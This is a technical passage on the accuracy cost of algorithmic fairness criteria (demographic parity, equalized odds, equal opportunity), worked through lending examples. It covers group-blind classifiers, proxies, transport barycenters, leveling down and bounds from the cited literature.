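Within a group, the lender can minimize errors at any acceptance rate from the share of people with scores above 1/2 to the share with scores of at least 1/2. These two shares differ only if some people score exactly 1/2, and the lender can accept or reject those people with equal accuracy. Parity adds no errors exactly when some acceptance rate is in every group's range.

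Base rates do not appear in this condition, and two examples from Xian and colleagues show how little they determine about the error that parity adds. In the first, the base rates are 1 and 1/2. Everyone in group 1 will repay, and everyone in group 2 has a score of exactly 1/2. A lender that accepts everybody satisfies parity, makes no errors in group 1, and errs on half of group 2. No classifier could do better on group 2, so none of the error is due to parity. The total variation bound is still tight, because it requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 1/2 and they add up to exactly 1/2.

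A tie at 1/2 isn't necessary. If everyone in group 2 had a score of 0.6, accepting everybody would still be the best policy, with or without parity. When nearly every applicant is a good risk, groups can have quite different default rates without any conflict between parity and accuracy.

In the second example, both base rates are 1/3. The features in group 1 determine the label, so a third of the group have a score of 1 and the rest have 0. The features in group 2 contain no information about the label, so everyone has a score of 1/3. The Bayes classifier accepts a third of group 1 and nobody in group 2. With equal group sizes, its error rate is (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6.

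The lender can reach parity by rejecting the good borrowers in group 1, which adds one error per changed decision, or by accepting a random third of group 2, which adds 1/3 of an error per changed decision on average. The second option is better and raises the overall error rate by 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18, to 2/9. The two groups repay equally often, but group 1 is the only one in which the lender can identify who will repay.

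| Population, with equal group sizes | Difference in base rates | 2019 lower bound on overall error | Bayes error | Fair error | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-group example | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Evenly spread scores | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2875 | 0.30 | 0.0125 |
| Base rates of 1 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Base rates of 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.056 |

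On noiseless data, demographic parity leaves the minimum classification error unchanged if and only if the groups have equal base rates. The condition for leaving error unchanged is much stricter in regression, where the groups must have identical score distributions. Classification only requires the same share of each group to score above a single threshold.

### Thresholding the fair regression

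Despite this difference, the lender can get the best fair classifier directly from the best fair regression. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) proved in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that this classifier accepts everyone for whom g* is at least 1/2, where g* is the best fair prediction under squared error. Calculating g* moves each group's scores to their W2 barycenter.

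The argument by ranks explains why. People at rank u in their own groups get the same decision, and accepting them instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions in proportion to

Σ pₛ(2Fₛ⁻¹(u) − 1).

This is positive when the weighted average of the groups' scores at rank u is above 1/2. That average is g*.

In the two-group example, a threshold of 1/2 accepts the 60% of each group whose fair prediction is 0.55 or 0.9. These are everyone with a score of 0.9 and, in group 2, the half of the others who draw 0.55 in the lottery, so this is the same classifier as before. (The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously over an interval, but random tie-breaking works here.)

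Gaucher and colleagues also express the cost in terms of the two sets of scores:

cost of fairness = E|η − 1/2| − E|g* − 1/2|.

The best decision on a score η is correct with probability 1/2 + |η − 1/2|, so accuracy depends on how far scores are from 1/2. Averaging the scores at a rank reduces the average distance only if some of them are above 1/2 and others below. In the example, the average distance is 0.34 for the Bayes scores and 0.22 for the fair predictions, a difference of 0.12.

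Since no score's distance from 1/2 can fall by more than the score moves, the formula gives two upper limits:

cost of fairness ≤ E|η − g*| ≤ √(cost of fairness in squared error).

In the example, the three quantities are 0.12 ≤ 0.14 ≤ 0.22. The limits are exact when everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.55 and everyone in group 2 has a score of 0.45, since all three quantities then equal 0.05. Gaucher and colleagues note that this result improves on the upper bound that del Barrio and colleagues derived for repaired features, which covered only two groups, required scores that change slowly with the features, and had a larger constant.

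The result also shows that strong demographic parity, the condition Jiang and colleagues use, need not reduce accuracy more than ordinary parity does, even though it requires parity at every threshold instead of just one. If a lender uses the W2 barycenter, the fair predictions have the same distribution in every group, so any threshold satisfies parity, and a threshold of 1/2 gives the lowest error rate possible under ordinary parity. An arbitrary W1 barycenter may not achieve this error rate. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the W1 barycenter may not be unique, and one of the two in our example loses 0.16 in accuracy instead of 0.12.

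Varying the threshold also clarifies how the increases in error that parity causes in regression and classification are related. Suppose a wrong acceptance has weight 2c and a wrong rejection has weight 2(1 − c), so both weights are 1 when c is 1/2. A lender that loses a lot on each default has a high c. Without a fairness constraint, it accepts people with scores above c, and under parity it accepts those with fair predictions above c. In the two-group example, parity raises the minimum weighted error by 0.4 × min(0.9 − c, c − 0.2) when c is between 0.2 and 0.9, and doesn't change it otherwise.

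| Threshold c | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of parity | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |

Averaged over all c from 0 to 1, the accuracy loss is 0.049, exactly the increase in mean squared error that parity causes in this population. The two are equal in general. At a rank where two groups' scores differ by d, the accuracy loss as a function of c is a triangle of width d and height 2p₁p₂d. Its area is p₁p₂d², which is also that rank's contribution to the increase in mean squared error. The increase in regression error is therefore an average of the accuracy losses for lenders with every possible threshold, and the loss for any one lender can be higher or lower.

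Gaucher and colleagues extended their theorem beyond the error rate, to measures such as the F-score. The F-score ignores correct rejections, which makes it popular when positive labels are rare. It is twice the share of the population whom the classifier correctly accepts, divided by the sum of the overall base rate and the acceptance rate. Without a fairness constraint, the best threshold θ solves

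θ × overall base rate = E[max(η − θ, 0)].

Under parity, the same equation holds with g* in place of η, and the lender accepts people with g* above the new θ. In the two-group example the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.37, and the highest F-score, which is always 2θ, falls from 0.82 to 0.74.

### More than two classes

Ranks are no longer available with three or more classes, because score vectors have no single order. The formula of Xian and colleagues still applies, and for a finite set of people it is a linear program. Let xᵢⱼ be the probability that the classifier assigns person i to class j, and let ηᵢⱼ be that person's score for the class. The program minimizes the average over all people of

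Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(1 − ηᵢⱼ),

subject to three conditions: no probability is negative, each person's probabilities add up to 1, and the average of xᵢⱼ within each group is qⱼ. The common shares qⱼ are themselves unknowns, so the program finds the best shared distribution of predictions and the best way to reach it at the same time. To allow some unfairness, we give each group its own shares and limit how far they may differ.

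A small example with three classes, A, B and C, and two equally large groups shows that here too, noise can make parity reduce accuracy. In group 1, half of the people have scores of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the other half have (0, 0.4, 0.6). Everyone in group 2 has (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). In both groups 30% of people belong to A, 40% to B and 30% to C, so the total variation bound is zero. The Bayes classifier predicts A or C for everyone in group 1 and B for everyone in group 2, with an error rate of (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. The best policy under parity is to assign each member of group 2 to A or C at random, with equal probability, because this adds 0.1 expected errors per person, while moving a member of group 1 to B would add 0.2. Parity therefore raises the minimum error by 0.05, to 0.55.

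The program also yields a rule for people who were not in the original data. Every linear program has a dual, which attaches a price to each constraint. Here this gives a price cₛⱼ for assigning a member of group s to class j, and the best classifier picks the class with the largest value of

ηⱼ − cₛⱼ,

with a lottery for ties. For each class, the prices average to zero over the groups, weighted by group size, so a class that carries a charge in one group carries a credit in another. In the example, a charge of 0.05 for A and C and a credit of 0.1 for B in group 1, with the signs reversed in group 2, gives the right decisions. Group 2's adjusted scores are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and the lottery decides between A and C.

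With two classes, the score adjustments reduce to the group thresholds derived earlier from Lagrange multipliers, and the weighted average of these thresholds is 1/2. With three classes, the possible scores form a triangle. The Bayes classifier divides it into three regions that meet at the center, where every class has probability 1/3. The adjustments shift this meeting point in a different direction for each group. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) shows that a linear adjustment of this kind also gives the best classifier under several other fairness criteria.

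### When the scores are estimates

A real lender has only estimates of the Bayes scores. Xian and colleagues give an algorithm that applies the transport solution to a trained model's scores, and they analyze how far the result can fall short of the best fair classifier. The basic argument requires only comparing two ways of calculating a classifier's error rate.

Let η̂ be the estimated score vector, and let D be half the average L1 distance between η̂ and η. If the lender calculates the error rate of any classifier as though η̂ were correct, its answer is off by at most D, because the two vectors cannot differ by more than half their L1 distance in any one class. The lender then picks the fair classifier with the lowest calculated error. Its true error is at most D above the calculated one, which is no higher than the calculated error of the best fair classifier, which is at most D above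 that classifier's true error. Hence

error of the chosen classifier − fair error ≤ 2D = E‖η̂ − η‖₁.

With two classes and a single number as the score, the right-hand side is 2E|η̂ − η|.

Suppose the lender in the two-group example believes that people in group 2 with a score of 0.2 have only a 0.05 chance of repaying. Accepting one of them then seems to add 0.9 expected errors, while rejecting someone in group 1 with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.8. So the lender chooses a common acceptance rate of 0.2 instead of 0.6, which raises its true error rate from 0.28 to 0.32. This increase of 0.04 is within the limit of 2 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

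The mistake affects the lender's estimate of the trade-off but not parity, which depends only on how many people the lender accepts in each group. Using its own scores, the lender would calculate a fair error of 0.26, which is lower than any fair classifier can achieve. A fair error calculated from a trained model can therefore be too low or too high, and only the formula with the true scores gives a lower bound.

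Xian and colleagues tested their algorithm on benchmarks including ACSIncome, which uses US census survey data to predict income, and BiasBios, a collection of online biographies used to predict which of 28 occupations each person has. Nobody knows the Bayes scores for either dataset, so here too the error rates of fair classifiers give only upper bounds on the fair error.

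## When the classifier cannot use group membership

In the two-group example, the lender reaches the fair error of 0.28 by accepting half of the low scorers in group 2 and none in group 1, so it has to know each applicant's group. The proof of the exact formula also relies on knowing the group, because it uses the best transport plan for each group separately. A group-blind lender must give everyone with the same features the same chance of acceptance, so its choice for one group restricts its choice for the other.

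The law may forbid separate rules for different groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code (1995), prohibits American employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so they may not set group-specific thresholds for those groups. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar limit in lending: with some exceptions, American financial institutions may not ask for or consider an applicant's race, yet they must prove that their decisions do not discriminate.

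Lower bounds on the fair error also hold for group-blind classifiers, because a group-aware classifier can ignore the group. Bounds on the cost of fairness may not hold, because hiding the group can also raise the Bayes error. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2 would repay. A group-blind lender is wrong half the time with or without parity, so its cost of fairness is 0, compared with 0.5 for a group-aware lender.

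### The two-group example without the group

Suppose the lender sees only whether an applicant's score is 0.9 or 0.2. The Bayes error is still 0.16, because the group adds nothing to what the score already shows about repayment. Let a and b be the probabilities of accepting a high and a low scorer. The parity gap is

(0.6a + 0.4b) − (0.2a + 0.8b) = 0.4(a − b),

so parity forces a = b. Everyone then has the same chance r of acceptance, and the error rate is 0.48 + 0.04r. The best the lender can do is reject everybody, with an error rate of 0.48 instead of 0.28. The cost of fairness is 0.32, compared with 0.12 for a group-aware lender.

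If the lender may leave a parity gap of δ, where δ is at most 0.4, it accepts high scorers with probability 2.5δ and rejects everyone else, which raises its error by 0.8 × (0.4 − δ). Each percentage point cut from the gap now adds 0.8 percentage points of error instead of 0.3. This is partly because for every three high scorers the lender rejects in group 1, it also rejects one in group 2, which widens the gap again.

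### What proxies do

The lender can do better if it sees other features that carry information about the group. Define

Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂.

Δ(x) is positive for features more common in group 1, negative for those more common in group 2, and zero for those equally common in both. In the example, it is 1 for a high score and −2/3 for a low one. If f(x) is the probability of accepting someone with features x, the parity gap is E[Δ(X)f(X)]. Accepting a person rather than rejecting them adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions and contributes Δ to the gap.

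A lower bound on the cost follows in one line. Under parity E[Δf] = 0, so for any number t,

E[(2η − 1)f] = E[(2η − 1 − tΔ)f] ≤ E[max(2η − 1 − tΔ, 0)].

Without the constraint, the lender could reach E[max(2η − 1, 0)]. Hence

cost of fairness ≥ E[max(2η − 1, 0)] − E[max(2η − 1 − tΔ, 0)].

Every t gives a valid bound, and by linear programming duality the best t gives the exact cost. In the example, t = 0.8 gives 0.32. The best classifier accepts people whose score is above 1/2 + tΔ/2 and, if necessary, decides randomly for people exactly at the threshold. This is Menon and Williamson's threshold in different units. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such thresholds to several sensitive features at once. The correction is then a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

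Now suppose the lender also sees whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. The district has no bearing on repayment, but 80% of group 1 live in the north and 80% of group 2 live in the south, whatever their score. The best fair classifier accepts all high scorers, rejects low scorers in the north, and accepts low scorers in the south with probability 5/7. It accepts 66% of each group, and the error rate falls from 0.48 to 0.314.

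| Share of group 1 in the north and of group 2 in the south | Fair error | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| 60% | 0.402 | 0.242 |
| 80% | 0.314 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.294 | 0.134 |
| 100% | 0.280 | 0.120 |

The better the features predict group membership, the less accuracy a group-blind lender loses in reaching parity. A bank that deletes the district from its data to avoid proxies would therefore lose more.

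But using the proxy changes who gets the loans. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) studied methods that use group membership during training to produce a group-blind classifier. They showed that when other features are correlated with the group, these methods still treat the groups differently, though indirectly. The methods also discriminate within groups and generally achieve a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than openly treating the groups differently.

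All of this happens in the example with districts. A low scorer from group 2 has a good chance of a loan in the south, while one in the north has no chance, although the two are equally likely to repay. Southern members of group 1 benefit from a correction meant for group 2.

The problem gets worse when district is a weaker proxy for group membership. If only 60% of each group live in their typical district, the best fair classifier accepts every low scorer in the south but only 5/7 of the high scorers in the north. Within the same group, a southerner with a 0.2 chance of repaying is then more likely to be accepted than a northerner with a 0.9 chance. The best group-aware rule never does this, because it accepts people in order of their scores within each group.

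*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a case from Lipton and colleagues in which a method of this kind reached parity by favoring people in fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who went into machine learning would be at a disadvantage, and the paper argues that such incentives could amplify the injustice the method is meant to address.

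Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, warn that guessing each applicant's group and then applying the group-aware rule to the guess generally fails to achieve fairness. With the 80% proxy, the best guess is group 1 for northerners and group 2 for southerners. The rule then accepts all high scorers and half of the southern low scorers. This gives acceptance rates of 64% for group 1 and 52% for group 2, so a parity gap of 0.12 remains.

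Learning the right correction from limited data is also harder when the classifier cannot use group membership. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) compared the extra error of group-aware and group-blind classifiers that must guarantee fairness with high probability. They attribute the group-blind classifier's additional loss to errors in predicting the group, and note that under very strict constraints the extra error may approach a constant, leaving a classifier of little use.

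### The transport problem for a group-blind predictor

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, solved the regression version of this problem for two groups. Their solution is again a barycenter, but with a different transport cost.

The first step is to remove the part of the feature distribution that the two groups share, because a group-blind predictor gives both groups the same predictions there and so cannot violate parity. In the two-group example, high scorers make up 0.6 of group 1 and 0.2 of group 2, which leaves a surplus of 0.4 for group 1. Low scorers make up 0.4 of group 1 and 0.8 of group 2, a surplus of 0.4 for group 2. A predictor is fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution, ν, on both surpluses.

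The second step is to count the people affected. The lender can't change predictions for the surplus alone, since everyone with the same features gets the same prediction. For each unit of surplus, 1/|Δ| units of the population have to move. Changing a prediction from η to y therefore costs

(η − y)²/|Δ|

per unit of surplus. The smallest increase in mean squared error under parity is the smallest total cost of moving both surpluses to a common distribution ν. People with Δ = 0 keep their Bayes scores.

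If the features reveal the group completely, each group's surplus is the whole group, and |Δ| is 1/p₁ in group 1 and 1/p₂ in group 2. The cost is then the squared distance weighted by group size, which gives the group-aware barycenter again. When features are almost equally common in both groups, |Δ| is close to zero and moving each unit of surplus has a very high cost, but there is little surplus to move.

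For a single pair the answer is explicit. If a person with values (η₁, Δ₁) from the first surplus must get the same prediction as a person with (η₂, Δ₂) from the second, the best common prediction is

(|Δ₂|η₁ + |Δ₁|η₂)/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|),

and the cost per unit of surplus is (η₁ − η₂)²/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|). The person whose features reveal more about the group moves further. In the two-group example, everyone gets the prediction 0.48, at a cost of 0.4 × 0.49/(5/3) = 0.118, the same as for a group-aware lender without a lottery.

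It is harder to decide whom to pair when the classifier cannot use group membership. A group-aware lender can match people by rank, but here each person has two relevant numbers, η and Δ, and gets only one prediction. Divol and Gaucher did not find a general formula like the one with quantiles, but they proved that the best fair prediction depends on the features only through η and Δ, assuming roughly that scores vary continuously even among people with the same Δ. Two people with the same expected outcome can thus get different predictions because one has features more typical of group 1. A person with a higher Bayes score can also get a lower prediction than someone with a lower score. Lipton and colleagues had already observed similar effects in experiments.

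Generali Lince and colleagues extended the theory to partial fairness by adding an unfairness penalty with weight λ to the squared error. A penalty based on squared W2 distance moves the predictions of every matched pair part of the way towards each other. With a penalty based on total variation, the lender gives a pair the same prediction if doing so adds less than λ to the squared error, and otherwise leaves both people's Bayes scores unchanged. The framework also covers a lender with a noisy record of group membership, which falls between the group-blind and group-aware cases.

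### When thresholding still works

A group-aware lender can get the best fair classifier by thresholding the best fair regression. Divol and Gaucher proved that a group-blind lender can do this at every threshold only if the classification problem is *nested*, meaning that a stricter lender also rejects everyone a more lenient lender rejects.

To see why, let f be any fair predictor and suppose the lender accepts people for whom f is above c. As before, a wrong acceptance has weight 2c and a wrong rejection has weight 2(1 − c). Thresholding f instead of the Bayes score η changes the decision about a person only if c lies between η and f, and the change adds 2|η − c| to the expected weighted error. Averaged over all c from 0 to 1, this increase equals (f − η)². The increase in squared error is therefore the average, over all thresholds, of the increase in weighted classification error.

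Therefore, no fair predictor f can have a lower cost than the average of the minimum classification costs. It can equal that average only if thresholding f gives a best fair classifier at essentially every threshold. If the best fair classifiers are nested, such an f exists, and it assigns each person the highest c at which the lender would still accept them. If they aren't nested, no single score can reproduce them all, so thresholding the fair regression must be suboptimal for some c.

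Group-aware problems are always nested, because a stricter lender removes people from the bottom of each group's ranking. Nesting can fail when the lender cannot use group membership, as in a small population with groups of equal size where the lender sees only an applicant's type.

| Type | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Bayes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
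| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

At c = 0.5, the unconstrained rule accepts types A and C, which together make up 20% of each group, so parity adds no error. At c = 0.4, it also accepts type B, and the acceptance rates become 70% and 50%. Rejecting everyone of type A closes this gap and adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the weighted error. Rejecting everyone of type B would also close it but would add 0.064, and accepting everyone of type D would add 0.32. Under parity, the lenient lender therefore rejects type A, which the stricter lender accepts.

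A group-aware lender would instead reject 40% of the type B applicants in group 1, which adds only 0.016 to the error. A lender that cannot use the group would have to reject type B applicants in both groups for the same effect, so it adds less error by rejecting the few applicants whose features reveal their group.

### Using the group at an earlier stage

An institution may have access to group membership even when that information is hidden from its classifier. Lazri and colleagues note that banks often have a compliance team that can see sensitive data and a separate modeling team that can't. They calculated accuracy-fairness frontiers for the four combinations of whether group membership is available and whether the features must first have the same distribution in both groups.

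For each of three datasets, researchers trained a generator to imitate the data, drew a million artificial people from it, and divided them into 256 cells of people with similar features. Once the cells are fixed, a linear program can find the best group-blind classifier by solving for the change in each cell's acceptance probability. When the classifier had to have equal error rates and equal false positive rates across groups, accuracy was lower without the group than with it, by 3% on the Adult income data and 10% on a law school dataset. These figures are not for demographic parity, and they depend on the cells, because a classifier that could distinguish people within a cell might predict both the label and the group better.

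In the other two situations, a transformation moves people between cells at random until the groups have the same distribution of features. The transformation may use group membership even if the later classifier cannot. For most combinations of criteria, this removed almost all of the difference between the groups and reduced the fair classifier's accuracy by about 2% or less on average. The loss reached 6% in one case.

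Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, proved that this kind of preparation can cause no loss under demographic parity if whoever prepares the data knows each person's group and can randomize. In the two-group example, a compliance team could sort each group by score into its top 20%, next 40% and bottom 40%, breaking ties at random, and give the modeling team only these bands. Every classifier based on the bands satisfies parity, and accepting the top two bands gives an error rate of 0.28, the same as the best group-aware classifier. The lender never sees the group, but the compliance team has used it to assign the bands.

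Lotteries can substantially reduce error. In one example from Agarwal and Deshpande, everyone in the first of two equal groups has the same features and a 3/4 chance of a positive label. In the second group, half have a 1/2 chance and half have none. Without a lottery, a lender can reach parity only by accepting everybody or nobody, and either choice is wrong half the time. Accepting a random half of the first group and the half of the second with a 1/2 chance reduces the error rate to 3/8. Agarwal and Deshpande also proved that the best group-aware classifier under parity needs a lottery at no more than one score in each group.

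Agarwal and Deshpande's theorems cover only group-aware classifiers, but lotteries can also help a group-blind lender. With the 80% district proxy, a lender using a lottery can reach parity at an error rate of 0.314. Without a lottery, it could reach parity only by treating everyone alike, which raises the error rate to 0.48. A lottery doesn't help a lender that sees only the score, because parity already forces it to accept everyone with the same probability. Agarwal and Deshpande also mention a practical drawback of lotteries, which is that the same person could apply twice and get different answers.

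## The cost of equalized odds and equal opportunity

A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity, so these criteria do not reduce the best achievable accuracy on noiseless data, whatever the base rates. A formula that uses only base rates, like the total variation bound of 2019, therefore cannot give a positive lower bound on the error of classifiers that satisfy either criterion.

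Any loss of accuracy comes from imperfect prediction, and it can be large even when base rates are equal. In the earlier population, a third of each group would repay. The lender knows exactly who they are in group 1, but everyone in group 2 has a score of 1/3. Since the lender can't tell good borrowers from bad ones in group 2, it accepts both equally often. Equalized odds then forces it to do the same in group 1, where it can tell them apart. The best it can do is reject everybody, which gives an error rate of 1/3. The Bayes error is 1/6, so equalized odds raises the error rate by 1/6, three times as much as demographic parity does in this population.

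Base rates still matter when prediction is imperfect. In the two-group example, a score of 0.9 implies the same probability of a positive label in both groups, but the groups contain different shares of high scorers. This difference alone gives the Bayes classifier a true positive rate of 0.871 in group 1 and 0.529 in group 2.

### The rates available in each group

Hardt and colleagues treated equalized odds as a problem in plane geometry. For one group, a classifier is a point on a graph with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. A classifier that accepts nobody is at (0, 0), and one that accepts everybody is at (1, 1). As the lender lowers its threshold, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the group's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic).

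Randomizing between two classifiers can reach any point on the line segment between them in ROC space, so each group's attainable points form a convex region. Without a fairness constraint, a lender that uses group membership can pick a different point for each group. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so that point must lie where the two regions overlap. The upper edge of the overlap is the lower of the two ROC curves at each false positive rate.

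This gives the true fair error only if the curves come from the Bayes scores. Hardt and colleagues proved that no information beyond the Bayes score and the group can lower that error. Before any fair classifier makes a decision, we can replace the applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same score and group. Both people have the same chance of repaying, so the error rates stay the same, and the new classifier uses only the score and the group.

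In the two-group example, each ROC curve consists of two straight lines. Group 1's curve bends at (0.158, 0.871) and group 2's at (0.030, 0.529). The first line of group 1 crosses the second line of group 2 where

5.516 × FPR = 0.515 + 0.485 × FPR,

which gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.102 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.564. The overall error rate is

0.48 × (1 − TPR) + 0.52 × FPR,

so moving along the edge of the overlap is worthwhile as long as the true positive rate rises at least 1.08 times as fast as the false positive rate. The slope is 5.5 before the crossing and 0.49 after it. The crossing is therefore the best common point, with an error rate of 0.262 and a cost of 0.102.

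To satisfy equalized odds, the lender rejects 35% of the high scorers in group 1 and accepts 7% of the low scorers in group 2. The error rate rises in both groups, from 0.14 to 0.309 in group 1 and from 0.18 to 0.216 in group 2. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of adjusting a classifier after training. Under mild assumptions, some useful classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but that classifier performs no better than the original did in its weakest group, and often worse.

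### Matching only the true positive rates

Equal opportunity requires the two points to have the same height but lets their horizontal positions differ. The best thresholds have an explicit form, which Sharma and colleagues give as

1/(2 − λ/π₁) in group 1 and 1/(2 + λ/π₂) in group 2.

Here π₁ and π₂ are the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and have the positive label. In the example, they are 0.31 and 0.17. As before, λ is the rate at which accuracy is traded for a smaller gap.

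In the example, λ is 0.276, which puts the thresholds at 0.9 for group 1 and 0.276 for group 2. The lender randomly rejects 39% of the high scorers in group 1, or 23.5% of the group. The low scorers in group 2 are below that group's threshold, so the lender accepts nobody new. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 0.529. The error rate is 0.254, and the cost is 0.094.

| Requirement | High scorers accepted in group 1 | Low scorers accepted in group 2 | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Cost of fairness |
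|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 61% | 0% | 0.328 | 0.180 | 0.094 |
| Equalized odds | 65% | 7% | 0.309 | 0.216 | 0.102 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 50% | 0.140 | 0.420 | 0.120 |

(In every row, the lender accepts all high scorers in group 2 and rejects all low scorers in group 1.)

Demographic parity favors accepting low scorers, whereas equal opportunity favors rejecting high scorers. Under parity, every acceptance counts the same, and accepting a low scorer adds fewer errors than rejecting a high scorer. Under equal opportunity, only people who would repay count. A high scorer has a 0.9 probability of repaying and a low scorer only 0.2, so rejecting a high scorer closes much more of the gap than accepting a low scorer.

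Requiring equal opportunity never lowers the best achievable accuracy more than requiring equalized odds does, because every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. Either requirement can lower accuracy more than demographic parity does, as in the earlier example of the population with base rates of 1/3.

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

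| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These losses are measured in profit rather than error rate, and they depend on how well this particular score predicts default. Still, equalized odds reduced profit by a fifth, which makes it hard to accept the claim in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) that Hardt and colleagues showed a lender can satisfy error-rate criteria with negligible loss of accuracy. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the loss is not always small.

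### Leveling down

In the two-group example, equal opportunity takes loans away from 23.5% of group 1, people with a 90% chance of repaying, without giving any more loans to group 2. Philosophers call this *leveling down* and have long used it to object to the view that equality matters in itself. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied this objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). In one of their examples, a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in one group can equalize detection rates by missing more in the other, which helps no patient.

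This happens because researchers usually require only equal rates and then maximize accuracy, which means equalizing the rates in whatever way loses the least accuracy, regardless of who gains or loses. It also happens on real data. In the credit study, Hardt and colleagues found that equalized odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, consider equalized odds a reasonable measure of fairness when a model simply predicts one group less well. They add that the remedy is weakest in this case, because changing thresholds can't raise that group's ROC curve. If the curve lies entirely below the other group's, the lender can match the two only by adding randomness to its decisions about the better-served group.

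Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equality. Suppose the lender in the example must reach a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in each group. It keeps its decisions for group 1 unchanged and accepts another 29% of group 2. This lowers accuracy by 0.087, a slightly smaller loss than under equal opportunity, and everyone who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one.

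This may not be better for group 2, because leveling up can harm some of the people it newly accepts. Four fifths of the new borrowers would default, and Weerts and colleagues assume in their own lending example that a loan harms a borrower who can't repay it. Raising group 2 all the way to group 1's rate of 0.871 would mean lending to another 58% of the group and would lower accuracy by 0.174.

Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria on the basis of incentives. A lender that only maximizes profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group. Under their criteria, poor prediction in one group costs the lender money in every group, so it has a reason to collect better data. The example supports this argument. Learning exactly who would repay in group 2 would lower the lender's error rate by 0.09 without a fairness constraint (from 0.16 to 0.07) and by 0.162 under equal opportunity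 (from 0.254 to 0.092), which is 1.8 times as much.

This defense works only if better data exist. Hardt and colleagues say that the company bears the cost, but in the example, the good borrowers in group 1 whom it turns away are also harmed until it gets such data.

Leveling down also depends on the lender being able to make fewer loans. Suppose it must lend to exactly 40% of all applicants, as the Bayes classifier does. Imposing equal opportunity then moves loans from 17% of group 1 to 17% of group 2, and both true positive rates become 0.63. This is redistribution, since some people gain and others lose. The same applies to a company with a fixed number of job interviews.

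Another defense is that the criteria express what the lender owes people, whether or not equality makes anybody better off. The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2022 that such criteria apply John Broome's principle of fairness, which says that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle is about the chances of actual individuals, which the criteria don't equalize. The example supports them. Under equal opportunity, good borrowers have the same average chance of a loan in both groups, but a good borrower with a score of 0.9 has a 61% chance in group 1 and is certain of a loan in group 2. A good borrower with a score of 0.2 has no chance in either group.

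All of these arguments assume the recorded labels are correct. If the labels are biased against one group, enforcing equal opportunity can make decisions more accurate relative to the true labels.

### Bounds that need less information

The geometric solution requires each group's whole ROC curve. *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) derives a simpler limit on accuracy by adapting Le Cam's method, a classical way to prove that two distributions are hard to tell apart.

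Let α be the overall base rate, and suppose it is at most 1/2. Then

accuracy = 1 − α + α × TPR − (1 − α) × FPR ≤ 1 − α + α × (TPR − FPR).

Under equalized odds the overall rates are also the rates within each group. Within a group, TPR − FPR is the difference between the probabilities that people with positive and with negative labels fall among those accepted. It can't exceed the total variation distance between the features of these two kinds of people. The lender must respect this limit in both groups, so the smaller distance counts. With TV₁ and TV₂ for the two distances, and covering base rates above 1/2 as well,

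accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) × min(TV₁, TV₂).

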